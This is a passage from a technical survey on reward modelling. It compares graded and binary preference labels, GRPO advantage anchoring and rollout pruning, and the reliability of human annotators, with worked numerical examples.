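| 2, 1, 0 | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 2, 1.5, 0 | +0.98 | +0.39 | −1.37 |
| 2, 0.5, 0 | +1.37 | −0.39 | −0.98 |

B ranks second and the full set of chosen-rejected pairs would be the same in every row, but GRPO raises B, lowers it or leaves it unchanged depending on its grade.

The anchor is still relative. If a fourth response also had a reward of 2, the mean would rise to 1.25 and B's advantage in the first row would fall from 0 to −0.30. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so the best of several terrible responses still gets a positive advantage.

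With few responses per prompt, chance has a large effect on the mean reward. In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) shows a response with a reward of 0.5 whose advantage changes sign when the group shrinks from eight responses to four. When Kim deliberately reversed the signs of 5% of advantages, accuracy fell by about four points.

To fix this, Kim generates one extra response and uses the median reward as the anchor. The middle response then has an advantage of zero, and training skips it. For rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, the median is 1.5, so B no longer has a positive advantage. Kim also replaces the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, here 0.5, which gives A an advantage of 1 and C an advantage of −3.

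On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 78.9% to 83.5% when two responses per prompt counted towards the update, and from 81.3% to 84.0% with four. With eight, where the mean is more stable, the gain was only 0.07 points. MC-GRPO uses the middle response as the standard for judging the others, but the model learns nothing from its text.

### Dropping middle rewards

Other methods discard responses near the middle to save computation, since a response with an advantage near zero barely affects the update. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates a large group of responses and trains only on the subset whose rewards vary most. It proves that this subset always consists of some of the highest-reward responses and some of the lowest.

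PODS matched the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times faster in all six settings tested, which covered mathematics and chemistry. In one of these settings, keeping the responses with the highest and lowest rewards worked better than choosing a subset at random, keeping only the highest rewards, or choosing an evenly spaced subset that includes the middle.

This is good evidence that models learn more from extreme responses when the number of training responses is fixed, but it doesn't show that middle responses do harm. *CPPO* (2025) argues that poor responses with small positive advantages can mislead the model. Accuracy rose as it discarded more of the responses with small advantages, up to 87.5%. But at high pruning rates, CPPO had a larger pool of responses than GRPO, so part of the gain may come from better extreme responses.

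Discarding a response can also distort the update. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. Their advantages sum to zero, but if training drops B and leaves the other two advantages unchanged, the sum is −0.39 and the update leans towards lowering probabilities. PODS recalculates the advantages within the subset, to 1 for A and −1 for C, but this lowers the anchor from 1.17 to 1.

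*Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) corrects the distortion with weights. The method randomly drops some of the responses whose advantages are below average in absolute value. If it drops half of them, each one it keeps counts twice as much relative to the other responses, so the expected update stays the same. The method also skips some prompts. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it was 2.37 times faster than GRPO and 3.36% more accurate on average. An unbiased method should match the original update on average, so the correction alone doesn't explain the higher accuracy.

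A response with a small advantage can also be fully correct rather than middling. Suppose five of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and the rewards are 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Correct answers then have an advantage of 0.77 and wrong ones −1.29, so a rule that removes responses with advantages near zero would remove correct answers first. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tested discarding correct answers on such problems until they equalled the wrong ones in number. Average accuracy fell from 34.5% to 33.2%, with almost no time saved. *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is more selective, removing responses that share both their advantage and most of their wording with another response. Applied to GRPO and two of its variants, this method made training on geometry problems about twice as fast and raised average accuracy by about 1.6%.

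Another argument for dropping middle-quality responses is that reward models score them less reliably. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model's scores with the actual correctness of model-written programs, ten for each of 164 coding problems. High and low scores predicted correctness more consistently than moderate ones. Keeping only the best and worst response per problem raised R², the share of the variation in correctness that the scores explain, from 0.89 to 0.95.

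The R² figures are weaker evidence than they look, because removing the middle of any range spreads out the remaining data, which raises R² even if the reward model is equally accurate everywhere. The direct comparison of scores with correctness is more convincing. Training with such filters also improved results on three coding benchmarks, by 7.9%, 0.7% and 10.0%.

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, science and code, where a program or an answer key can check the result. The rewards in PODS combine correctness with points for format, so a wrong answer in perfect format earns two points out of three, and dropping it loses little. Xu and colleagues warn that training may behave differently in open-ended conversation. There, a middling reward may belong to a sound but plain answer, or to one that half the users would love.

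## When a grade adds information and when it adds noise: the statistics

Liu and colleagues prove that, under one condition, graded labels never leave a reward model more room to overfit than binary labels do. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that reducing grades to wins and losses recovers the true ranking with fewer mistakes. These results seem to conflict on whether developers should keep grades, but each follows from different assumptions about annotators.

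### Grades that are right on average

Liu and colleagues code each label as a number between 0 and 1, representing the share of people who would prefer the first response. A win is 1, a loss is 0, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. Their condition, marginal unbiasedness, is that the average label for a pair equals the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. Binary labels meet it automatically, because the average of ones and zeros is the share of wins, but graded labels may not.

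Responses A and C have true rewards of 2 and 0, and 88% of people prefer A. If annotators may declare a tie and each tie is coded as 0.5, the average label matches that preference rate when 76% choose A and 24% declare a tie, since 0.76 plus half of 0.24 is 0.88. Under the Rao-Kupper tie model, A wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%, so the average label is 0.83. A developer who used this coding would then estimate a reward gap of 1.6 instead of 2. Liu and colleagues reject the Rao-Kupper model as needlessly complicated, because a reward model doesn't have to predict how often people tie. But if people do produce ties as the Rao-Kupper model describes, coding them as 0.5 underestimates the reward gap.

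The argument for the condition is the wisdom of the crowd. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that 787 people at a fair had guessed the weight of an ox at 1,197 pounds on average, when the true weight was 1,198. They were all guessing in pounds, whereas an annotator who ticks "slightly better" isn't stating a percentage. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Their experiments use 80%, and their lay summary for the ICML conference uses 60%. The choice matters a good deal, because these three figures correspond to reward gaps of 1.10, 1.39 and 0.41.

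### A binary label as a grade plus a coin toss

The proof starts by randomly converting grades into binary labels. For example, a label of 0.75 becomes a win with probability 0.75 and a loss otherwise. Under marginal unbiasedness, these wins and losses occur exactly as often as they do in ordinary binary labels. A binary label is therefore equivalent to a graded label with added randomness that carries no information about the responses.

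Liu and colleagues measure the harm from that extra randomness with the Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of models can fit pure noise. The calculation assigns each training example a random sign, plus or minus, and finds the model whose losses correlate best with the signs. A stronger correlation means more room for overfitting, and the complexity appears in a standard bound on the difference between a model's loss on training data and on new data.

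The Bradley-Terry loss is linear in the label, and the best fit over all models is a maximum of such linear functions, so the best fit is convex in the labels. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a random input with its average never raises the expected value of a convex function. The grade is the average of the coin toss, so using the grade instead never raises the complexity.

The theorem doesn't quantify the benefit. It also concerns only finite datasets, because both kinds of label have the same average loss and so lead to the same reward model when data is unlimited.

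### Simulated annotators who never pick the worse response

To test the theorem, Liu and colleagues generated several kinds of label for the same pairs with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, converting its reward gaps into win probabilities. The raw gaps made most pairs look one-sided, so they divided the gaps by about 6.7, which put the most common probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7. They then trained two small reward models on each kind of label. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

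| Labels | Llama 1B, held-out | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

Adding a tie label raised RewardBench accuracy by about 3.5 points on both Llama and Gemma. Two more levels added 0.8 points on Llama and nothing on Gemma. With hinge loss instead, going from two levels to five raised Llama's accuracy by only 0.8 points in total.

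These gains depend on how the simulation assigns grades. It always picks one of the two levels on either side of the true probability. If 65% of people prefer a response, the five-level annotator labels it 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability and never prefers the other response. The binary annotator picks the other response 35% of the time. The binary label's variance is about ten times the five-level label's (0.23 against 0.02). The experiment confirms that less noisy labels train better reward models, but it can't show that human grades are less noisy than human choices, because that assumption is built into the simulation.

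A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about one point on both models, while RewardBench results varied without a clear pattern for shares up to 75%. Ties had a larger effect on confidence. Liu and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions were from the exact probabilities, using a loss on which always answering "50%" scores 0.69. Without ties, Llama scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, both worse than always answering "50%". With 25% ties, they scored 0.33 and 0.60. The models learned nothing from ties alone, since giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

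### The model in which binary labels win

Xu and colleagues study labels from −K to K without a zero. With K = 3, these are the HelpSteer strength labels once the "no difference" pairs are left out. The sign gives the winner and the size gives the strength. In their model, the probability of label k for a pair with reward gap d is

P(k) = exp(φ(sign(k)·d) + ψ(k)) / (sum of the same expression over all labels).

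The function φ controls how the gap affects the winner, and ψ controls how common each size is. With φ(d) = d/2, the winner follows the Bradley-Terry model.

They compare two ways of deciding which response is better after L comparisons. One adds up the labels and looks at the sign of the total. The other first replaces each label by +1 or −1, so that the response with more votes wins. For large L, the probability that the vote count gives the right answer approaches

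Φ(√L · sinh(d/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and sinh the hyperbolic sine. For the total of the graded labels it approaches

Φ(√L · sinh(d/2) / √(1 + cosh²(d/2)/S)),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and S is the squared mean of the label sizes divided by their variance. The extra denominator is above one unless all labels have the same size.

If sizes 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, S is 6. The graded total then needs 21% more comparisons than the vote count to be equally reliable at a gap of 1, and 40% more at a gap of 2. Xu and colleagues also prove the stronger result that the vote count's error probability becomes negligible relative to the graded total's as the number of comparisons grows. They prove the same for rankings of many items, measuring error by the share of pairs in the wrong order.

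Xu and colleagues ran simulations with labels drawn from this model, and the results agree with the theory. With 40 items, vote counts misordered fewer pairs than graded totals in every setting. With only two items, graded totals did better when there were few comparisons, probably because they tie less often. Xu and colleagues count a tie as an error, and 50 nearly even votes split exactly in half about one time in ten.

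### A vote with a random weight

The result holds because the exponent in the model is a sum of two terms. One contains the sign of the label and the gap d, through φ, and the other contains only the size of the label, through ψ. The probability of a label is therefore the probability of its sign multiplied by the probability of its size, and the second factor doesn't depend on d. Once we know which response won, the strength of the win gives no further information about the gap.

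Xu and colleagues suggest badminton scores as an application of their model. In it, a player who wins a game is no more likely to win it 21–2 against a beginner than against an equal. If that were true, adding up points would weight some games more than others for no reason, and counting games would be better. An annotator who chooses 3 would likewise have three times the influence of one who chooses 1, purely by chance.

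The theorem therefore shows a weakness of adding up grades, not of collecting them. A method that maximises the likelihood of the labels uses

log P(k) = log σ(±d) + log(probability of size |k|),

with a plus sign for a win and a minus sign for a loss. Only the first term contains d, so the estimated gap is the same with or without the grade. A developer who fits this model loses nothing by keeping the grades.

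The warning does apply to training losses that use the numeric size of a label directly. If the sizes were arbitrary and equally common, the weighted loss with weights of 1, 2 and 3 would still estimate the gap correctly on average, but its estimates would have 17% more variance than those of the plain loss.

The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they can't both apply to the same graded data. Suppose that labels follow Xu and colleagues' model and are coded as numbers between 0 and 1. Let u be the average code among wins and v the average among losses. Both are the same for every pair, because the sizes don't depend on p, the probability that the first response wins. The average label is then pu + (1 − p)v, which equals p for pairs with different win rates only if u is 1 and v is 0, so every win must be coded 1 and every loss 0. Marginal unbiasedness therefore holds in this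 model only when the labels are effectively binary.

### Films, basketball and the size of a win

Xu and colleagues support their model with data from basketball, film ratings and UltraFeedback, where large differences are rarer than small ones. These data show how often each size occurs overall, but they don't show that size is unrelated to the gap, which the theorem assumes.

They also tested the two methods on the MovieLens film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they took the users who had given the two films different ratings, used 70% of them to decide which film was better, and checked how often the other 30% agreed. Vote counts predicted these users' preferences better than summed rating differences did. The p-value of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷⁷ shows that this advantage was consistent but doesn't measure its size.

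The test also favours vote counts by design, because it scores only the direction of each held-out preference. Suppose 60% of users rate one film a point higher and 40% rate the other film three points higher. Counting votes selects the first film, which is right for 60% of new users. Summing the rating differences selects the second, which is right for only 40% but may better reflect users' total enjoyment. A developer can't use the data to decide whether to aim for matching most users' preferences or increasing total enjoyment.

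### What a grade tells us about the gap

The ordered-logit model makes the opposite assumption about label sizes, that a larger gap between two responses produces more "much better" labels. Afsharrad and colleagues had some success training reward models on this assumption. The ordered-logit model also lets us calculate exactly how much information a grade adds.

The Fisher information of a label measures how precisely we can estimate an unknown number from it, here the gap. For a large number n of independent labels, the variance of the best estimate is about 1/(n × information). *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the version for many unknowns, where the inverse of an information matrix gives the covariance of the estimates. For a single gap, the information equals the average squared push, where the push is again minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap.

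For example, thresholds at −log 3, 0 and log 3 (about −1.1, 0 and 1.1) divide the perceived gap into four labels. Merging the two labels on each side of zero gives back the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows each label's probability and how each label shifts the estimated gap.

| Label | Probability, gap 0 | Push, gap 0 | Probability, gap 2 | Push, gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.71 | +0.29 |
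| Slightly better | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.17 | −0.59 |
| Slightly worse | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.08 | −0.84 |
| Much worse | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.04 | −0.96 |

At a gap of 0, the average squared push is (0.75² + 0.25²)/2, or 0.31. A binary label's push there is ±0.5, so its average squared push is 0.25. At a gap of 2, weighting the squared pushes by their probabilities gives 0.21, compared with 0.105 for the binary label. The same calculation for other gaps gives the following.

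| Gap | Binary label | Four-level label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.290 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.212 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.114 | 2.51 |

A grade therefore adds least where the two responses are nearly equal. Even an annotator who reported the perceived gap exactly would provide information of only 1/3, whatever the true gap. Near a tie, the binary label provides three quarters of that. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also notes that one Bradley-Terry label carries the most information near an even split. At a gap of 2, 88% of binary labels favor the better response, so one more such label adds little information. A "slightly better" label is more useful because it lowers an estimate that has become too high.

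A developer would need about 38 binary labels or 19 graded ones to estimate a gap of 2 with a standard error of 0.5. For a gap of 0, the numbers are 16 and 13. Medical statisticians have found savings of a similar size. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* cites a result by Armstrong and Sloan that reducing a graded outcome to two categories raises the variance of the estimated effect by 25 to 50%.

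Under this model, even adding up the grades is more reliable than counting votes. With the four labels coded as −2, −1, 1 and 2 and a gap of 2, counting votes takes about 21% more comparisons to be equally reliable. The advantage of binary labels in *When Less Is More* thus comes from the assumption about label sizes, not from the counting method alone.

### When the extra precision is useful

A developer who only wants to pick the better response gains little from a precise estimate of a large gap in quality. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on the reward lost by choosing whichever response the reward model scores highest, in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. Without any assumption about how clear people's preferences are, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the reward model's squared error. As preferences become very clear, the bound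 approaches the squared error. For a squared error of 0.01, the two bounds are about 0.22 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

A grade adds the most information about the quality gap between two responses when one is clearly better, which is also when picking the winner requires the least precision. The extra information matters more when training uses the size of the reward, as GRPO does.

Grades of single responses can also record how good each response is, which comparisons cannot. For example, two responses that both score 5 produce the same tie as two that both score 1. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proves, for its model of ratings, that reducing a set of ratings to a ranking always loses Fisher information, even if the ranking keeps every tie.

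These calculations assume that the developer knows the thresholds and that all annotators share them. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its model, each user approves every item above a private threshold. Even though all users agree on the true order and make no mistakes, a near-perfect ranking of n items takes on the order of n² users, compared with n log n well-chosen comparisons. For 100 items, that is roughly 10,000 users against several hundred comparisons, again ignoring constants. Private scales affect strength labels less, because they change the size of the label but not the winner.

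### The price of a grade

A grade is worth collecting only if it adds more information than the extra binary labels annotators could produce in the same time. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction-following, annotators spent about 180 seconds on each comparison of two responses. Suppose that choosing a strength level adds 10 seconds, an eighteenth of the time needed for another comparison. In the ordered-logit example, the grade adds as much information as a quarter of a binary label at a gap of 0 and a whole label at a gap of 2. Grading would therefore be the better use of time if it took less than 45 seconds at a gap of 0, or less than about three minutes at a gap of 2.

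A grade compares well with another label on the same pair, because most of the annotation time goes into reading the responses. But a developer can also spend that time on a new pair, which may teach the reward model about features that didn't differ between the first pair's responses. A grade only refines what the model learns from the pair it belongs to.

Scoring responses one at a time is often slower than comparing them in pairs. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave a number for every item, such as the distance between two cities, and the others said which of two items had the higher number. Scoring took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long, but it also required more answers, since each comparison covers two items.

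Shah and colleagues then converted the scores into comparisons and found that direct comparisons had lower error rates in all seven tasks. The rates were 17% against 46% for distances, but 29% against 31% for advertising taglines, where "error" meant disagreement between workers. People don't compare two items by first scoring each one. If they did, scores would be at least as good as direct comparisons, because converting scores into comparisons can only lose information. Strength labels could also be worse than plain comparisons if asking for a grade made annotators choose the winner less carefully.

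Rushing also makes each label less informative. In the model from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, an annotator who gives half as much attention responds to only half of the gap between two responses. When the annotator is almost equally likely to choose either response, each label carries a quarter of the information, so collecting twice as many labels in the same time would still yield only half as much information in total.

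Developers may be able to measure preference strength without asking annotators to grade it. People usually decide faster when their preference is strong, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes decision times as essentially free to collect. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that decision times help most on strong preferences, where choices alone reveal little, just as the ordered-logit calculation suggests for grades. Binary labels are most informative on close pairs, which also take the longest to judge.

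### A test that separates the two models

Whether grades carry this extra information depends on how people use the scale. Afsharrad and colleagues' model succeeded at predicting strength labels, but this doesn't prove that the labels carry the information, because a model that predicted only the winner and guessed the strength from overall frequencies would also often come within one level of the correct label.

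With several annotators per pair, one can test directly whether those who choose the more popular response call it "much better" more often when more of the other annotators choose it too. In Xu and colleagues' model, the share of these annotators who say "much better" is the same for every pair. In the ordered-logit example, the share is 50% when annotators split evenly, 65% when 73% of them agree on the winner, and 81% when 88% agree.

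## How reliable human grades are

Researchers have tested the reliability of human grades in four ways. They have asked the same person to grade a pair again, compared different people's grades, checked whether a strong grade predicts which response others choose, and trained reward models with and without the grades. A grade can pass one test and fail another. For example, someone who always prefers short answers gives highly repeatable grades, but other people may disagree with them.

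### Asking the same person again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Participants used a five-point scale to rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The table shows how often they picked the same winner, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

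| First grade | Same winner | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

Strong preferences look more stable than slight ones, but the sample is too small to be sure. The difference is 15 points with a standard error of 11, which gives a 95% interval of −7 to 37. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the judgements as independent when they come from only ten people. Reliably detecting a true difference of 15 points would take about 150 repeated pairs of each kind. The researchers nevertheless dropped the "slightly better" pairs when they tested their models, leaving 291 of the 673 pairs that had a winner.

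The slight preferences probably carry some information, because participants chose the same winner again 58.6% of the time, compared with about 41% if they had answered at random and declared ties at the rate in the main data (18%). Both figures count a switch to "about the same" as inconsistent, which is why the random rate is below half.

The Bradley-Terry model also predicts inconsistency. If we ignore ties, a person who picks the better response 80% of the time would make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. So the overall figure shows that a single label is a noisy measure of people's preferences, not that they lack stable ones.

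Repeated ratings can look steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. But these ratings did not measure which response was better, and on a preference scale one point can be the difference between a slight win and a tie.

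Asking annotators to confirm their labels is a poor substitute for having them label the same responses again. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people don't notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that preference annotators also fail to notice such swaps.

### How often people agree

Two annotators sometimes agree by luck, so many studies report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues used a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and found a kappa of 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2. Kappa was slightly higher, at 0.43, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Agreement there was higher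 on law (0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

Two of these experts agreed 71.4% of the time. A model trained on their labels can exceed that rate by learning the majority view. For example, if 83% of experts favoured the same response in every pair, two of them would agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always predicted the favourite would match 83% of their votes. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for such models, which is therefore too low.

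Agreement depends heavily on how hard the pair is to compare. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite figures from an earlier OpenAI study of summaries. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from the same model, and 80% on the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the initial disagreement was therefore probably oversight, although discussion can also persuade people to give way.

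Better instructions also reduce disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images, raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75% by rewriting its instructions.

Much higher figures usually don't come from single judgements of close pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, reports a reliability of about 0.97, but this compares average preferences in two random halves of the data, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual votes. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.97 on average. Such a high correlation is easier to reach when the responses differ widely in quality, because raters can easily tell an excellent answer from a useless one.

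### Crowdworkers and experts

MultiPref has labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used them to test whether it matters whom a developer hires. The two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of pairs. To avoid breaking ties within a group, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups still gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, and preferred opposite responses in 9.2%.

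Chance alone could produce that many reversals. Suppose that both groups have the same tastes, and that 80% of people prefer the same response in every pair. If two crowdworkers agree on a winner and two experts agree on a winner, the groups will still contradict each other in

2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 11%

of cases. Better evidence that the groups differ comes from three AI judges, which all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. If the groups differed only by chance, the judges should have matched both equally well. This doesn't show whether the experts were right more often, held different values or simply gave noisier labels.

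The choice of annotator group did not change the ranking of the six models that wrote the responses, because most differences on individual items cancelled out. But Jha estimates that the choice of group would change a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. Reward-model training uses each label separately, so it may be more sensitive to the choice of annotators, but Jha did not test this.

### Does a strong grade predict other people's choices?

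If strength labels reflect real differences between responses, annotators should agree more often on pairs that others grade as clear wins. Khorasani and colleagues, who developed margins that vary with the prompt, tested this on HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's vote, kept the pair only if all the other annotators preferred the same response, and checked whether the vote they had set aside matched. Repeating this for each annotator gave 7,165 votes on 2,467 pairs.

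| Average strength of the other votes | Votes set aside | Same winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger grades predict higher agreement in these data. Agreement was 3.65 points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 4.3. In a larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 votes, the difference was 4.2 points.

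But the rates are suspiciously high. A pair with three votes yields three observations if the annotators are unanimous. If they split two to one, it yields only the dissenter's, because setting aside either majority vote leaves two votes that disagree. The totals therefore fit 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones, which would mean annotators split on fewer than 5% of pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues found strong disagreement on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

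Filtering may well explain this. HelpSteer2-Preference leaves out pairs whose three closest labels differ by more than two points. If HelpSteer3 went through the same filter, agreement in the upper two groups had to be perfect. When two votes average more than 1.5, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3, and any vote for the other response would differ from it by at least three points, so the filter would have removed the pair. A fairer test would use all the votes collected before filtering.

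Khorasani and colleagues say the audit does not show that the levels are equally spaced, although they use equally spaced margins of 1, 2 and 3. A strong grade may reflect a large difference in quality or a prompt that people judge with little noise, and the audit measures neither the difference nor the noise. Agreement was perfect in both upper groups, so it also cannot be used to measure the distance between them.

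They also deny that the labels are calibrated, which would mean that each label corresponds to a known probability of agreement. The 96% applies only when all the other annotators already agree. It isn't the chance that a randomly chosen person would confirm one annotator's "slightly better", so developers can't use it to check Liu and colleagues' suggestion that this label should mean 75% of people would prefer the response.

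### Noise, taste and unclear prompts

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat disagreement as noise when it results from inattention, mistakes or unclear instructions, and as signal when it results from people's beliefs and experiences. Developers should reduce the noise through training and pilot studies, but keep a record of the signal. Stricter instructions can remove both. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

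Besides length, Zhang and colleagues traced strong disagreement to causes that mostly look like signal rather than noise: formatting (20% of their MultiPref sample and 32% of their HelpSteer2 sample), prompts with several reasonable readings (20% and 22%) and aesthetic taste (14% and 22%). In 20% of the MultiPref sample, annotators disagreed about which of two refusals was better. More than one cause could apply to a pair.

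Zhang and colleagues studied only strong disagreement, so the causes they found may not explain why people disagree about close pairs. Gooding and Mansoor give an example from the summaries, where 22 annotators split evenly over two summaries of a post about a road trip. One is a question about whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the other adds a question about the best route. The annotators may have had different tastes, or most of them may have seen little difference and guessed.

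To test whether such pairs are useful, Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the lowest agreement, those with the highest, a balanced range of agreement, and a random sample. The balanced range gave the most accurate model on 1,267 test pairs, and the lowest-agreement pairs gave the least accurate one. The table shows how well each model's scores matched expert ratings of other summaries, measured by Kendall's τ.

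| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Highest agreement | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Balanced range | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Random sample | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

A model learns little from training only on pairs that annotators disagree about. When mixed with clearer pairs, they seem to help the model recognise coherence and relevance, perhaps because the responses in the clearest pairs differ mainly in obvious errors. However, the balanced range did much worse on factual consistency, so the best mixture depends on what the developer wants the model to learn.

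### Confident scores for divided opinions

Reward models often score one response well above the other when people have no preference. On MultiPref pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them called the pair a tie. For a Bradley-Terry model they trained on majority labels, the averages were 79% and 66%. Training on every individual label reduced these to 67% and 58%, but the model's probabilities for strongly contested pairs were still similar to those for agreed ones.

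They had more success with a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. Much as in the ordered-logit model, thresholds on the difference between two rewards separate ties, slight preferences and significant preferences, but here the thresholds are fixed at 0.5 and 1.5. If a response's reward has a high variance, the model can predict significant preferences in both directions, which a single reward cannot represent.

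On MultiPref, this model predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels (66.4% and 66.3%). It was better at finding disagreement. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, it identified the contested one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley-Terry model and 50% for guessing. On HelpSteer2, the two models scored 58.2% and 48.2%.

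Strength labels probably contributed to this result. An earlier version of the method, which ignored ties and didn't distinguish slight from significant preferences, predicted only 53.3% of MultiPref preferences correctly and identified the contested pair 54.9% of the time. But that version also treated the two rewards as independent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A 61.5% success rate is also too low for a developer to rely on the model to find contested pairs without more human votes.

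### Training on stated strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tests strength labels directly. Its method ranks preferences from strongest to weakest and trains the reward gaps to follow the same order. It doesn't need numbers for the levels, and it can rank each annotator's preferences separately, so it doesn't matter if one person uses "significantly better" more freely than another.

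The ranking uses the Plackett-Luce model, with reward gaps in place of rewards and a fixed zero at the bottom. For a strong preference with gap d₁ and a weaker one with gap d₂, the loss is

−log [exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1)] − log σ(d₂).

The second term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the weaker preference. When both gaps are zero, the push is 2/3 on the stronger preference and 1/6 on the weaker one. With only one preference in the ranking, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

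Kaufmann and colleagues tried three measures of preference strength on MultiPref: the annotator's own label, the agreement among the four annotators, and the time an annotator took. They trained each version 30 times with different data splits and tested it on RewardBench 2.

- Stated strength raised the score by 0.6 points over Bradley-Terry, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.414).
- Agreement raised it by 3.0 points. This version matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs.
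- Response time performed poorly, although it had worked well in simulations.

The result for stated strength doesn't show that the labels are useless. A p-value of 0.414 implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about two. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that many rankings contained no information about strength, because the method needs preferences with different strength labels from the same annotator. They also suspect that the labels are noisy. Response times may have failed because they included the time annotators spent grading strength, choosing categories and writing justifications.

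Agreement between annotators is a better signal than a strength label, but it costs much more. Measuring it takes four people per pair, and the same budget could buy one judgement on each of four pairs. A strength label takes one person a few extra seconds. The experiment compares what a model can learn from each signal on the same pairs, so it doesn't show which signal is the better use of money.

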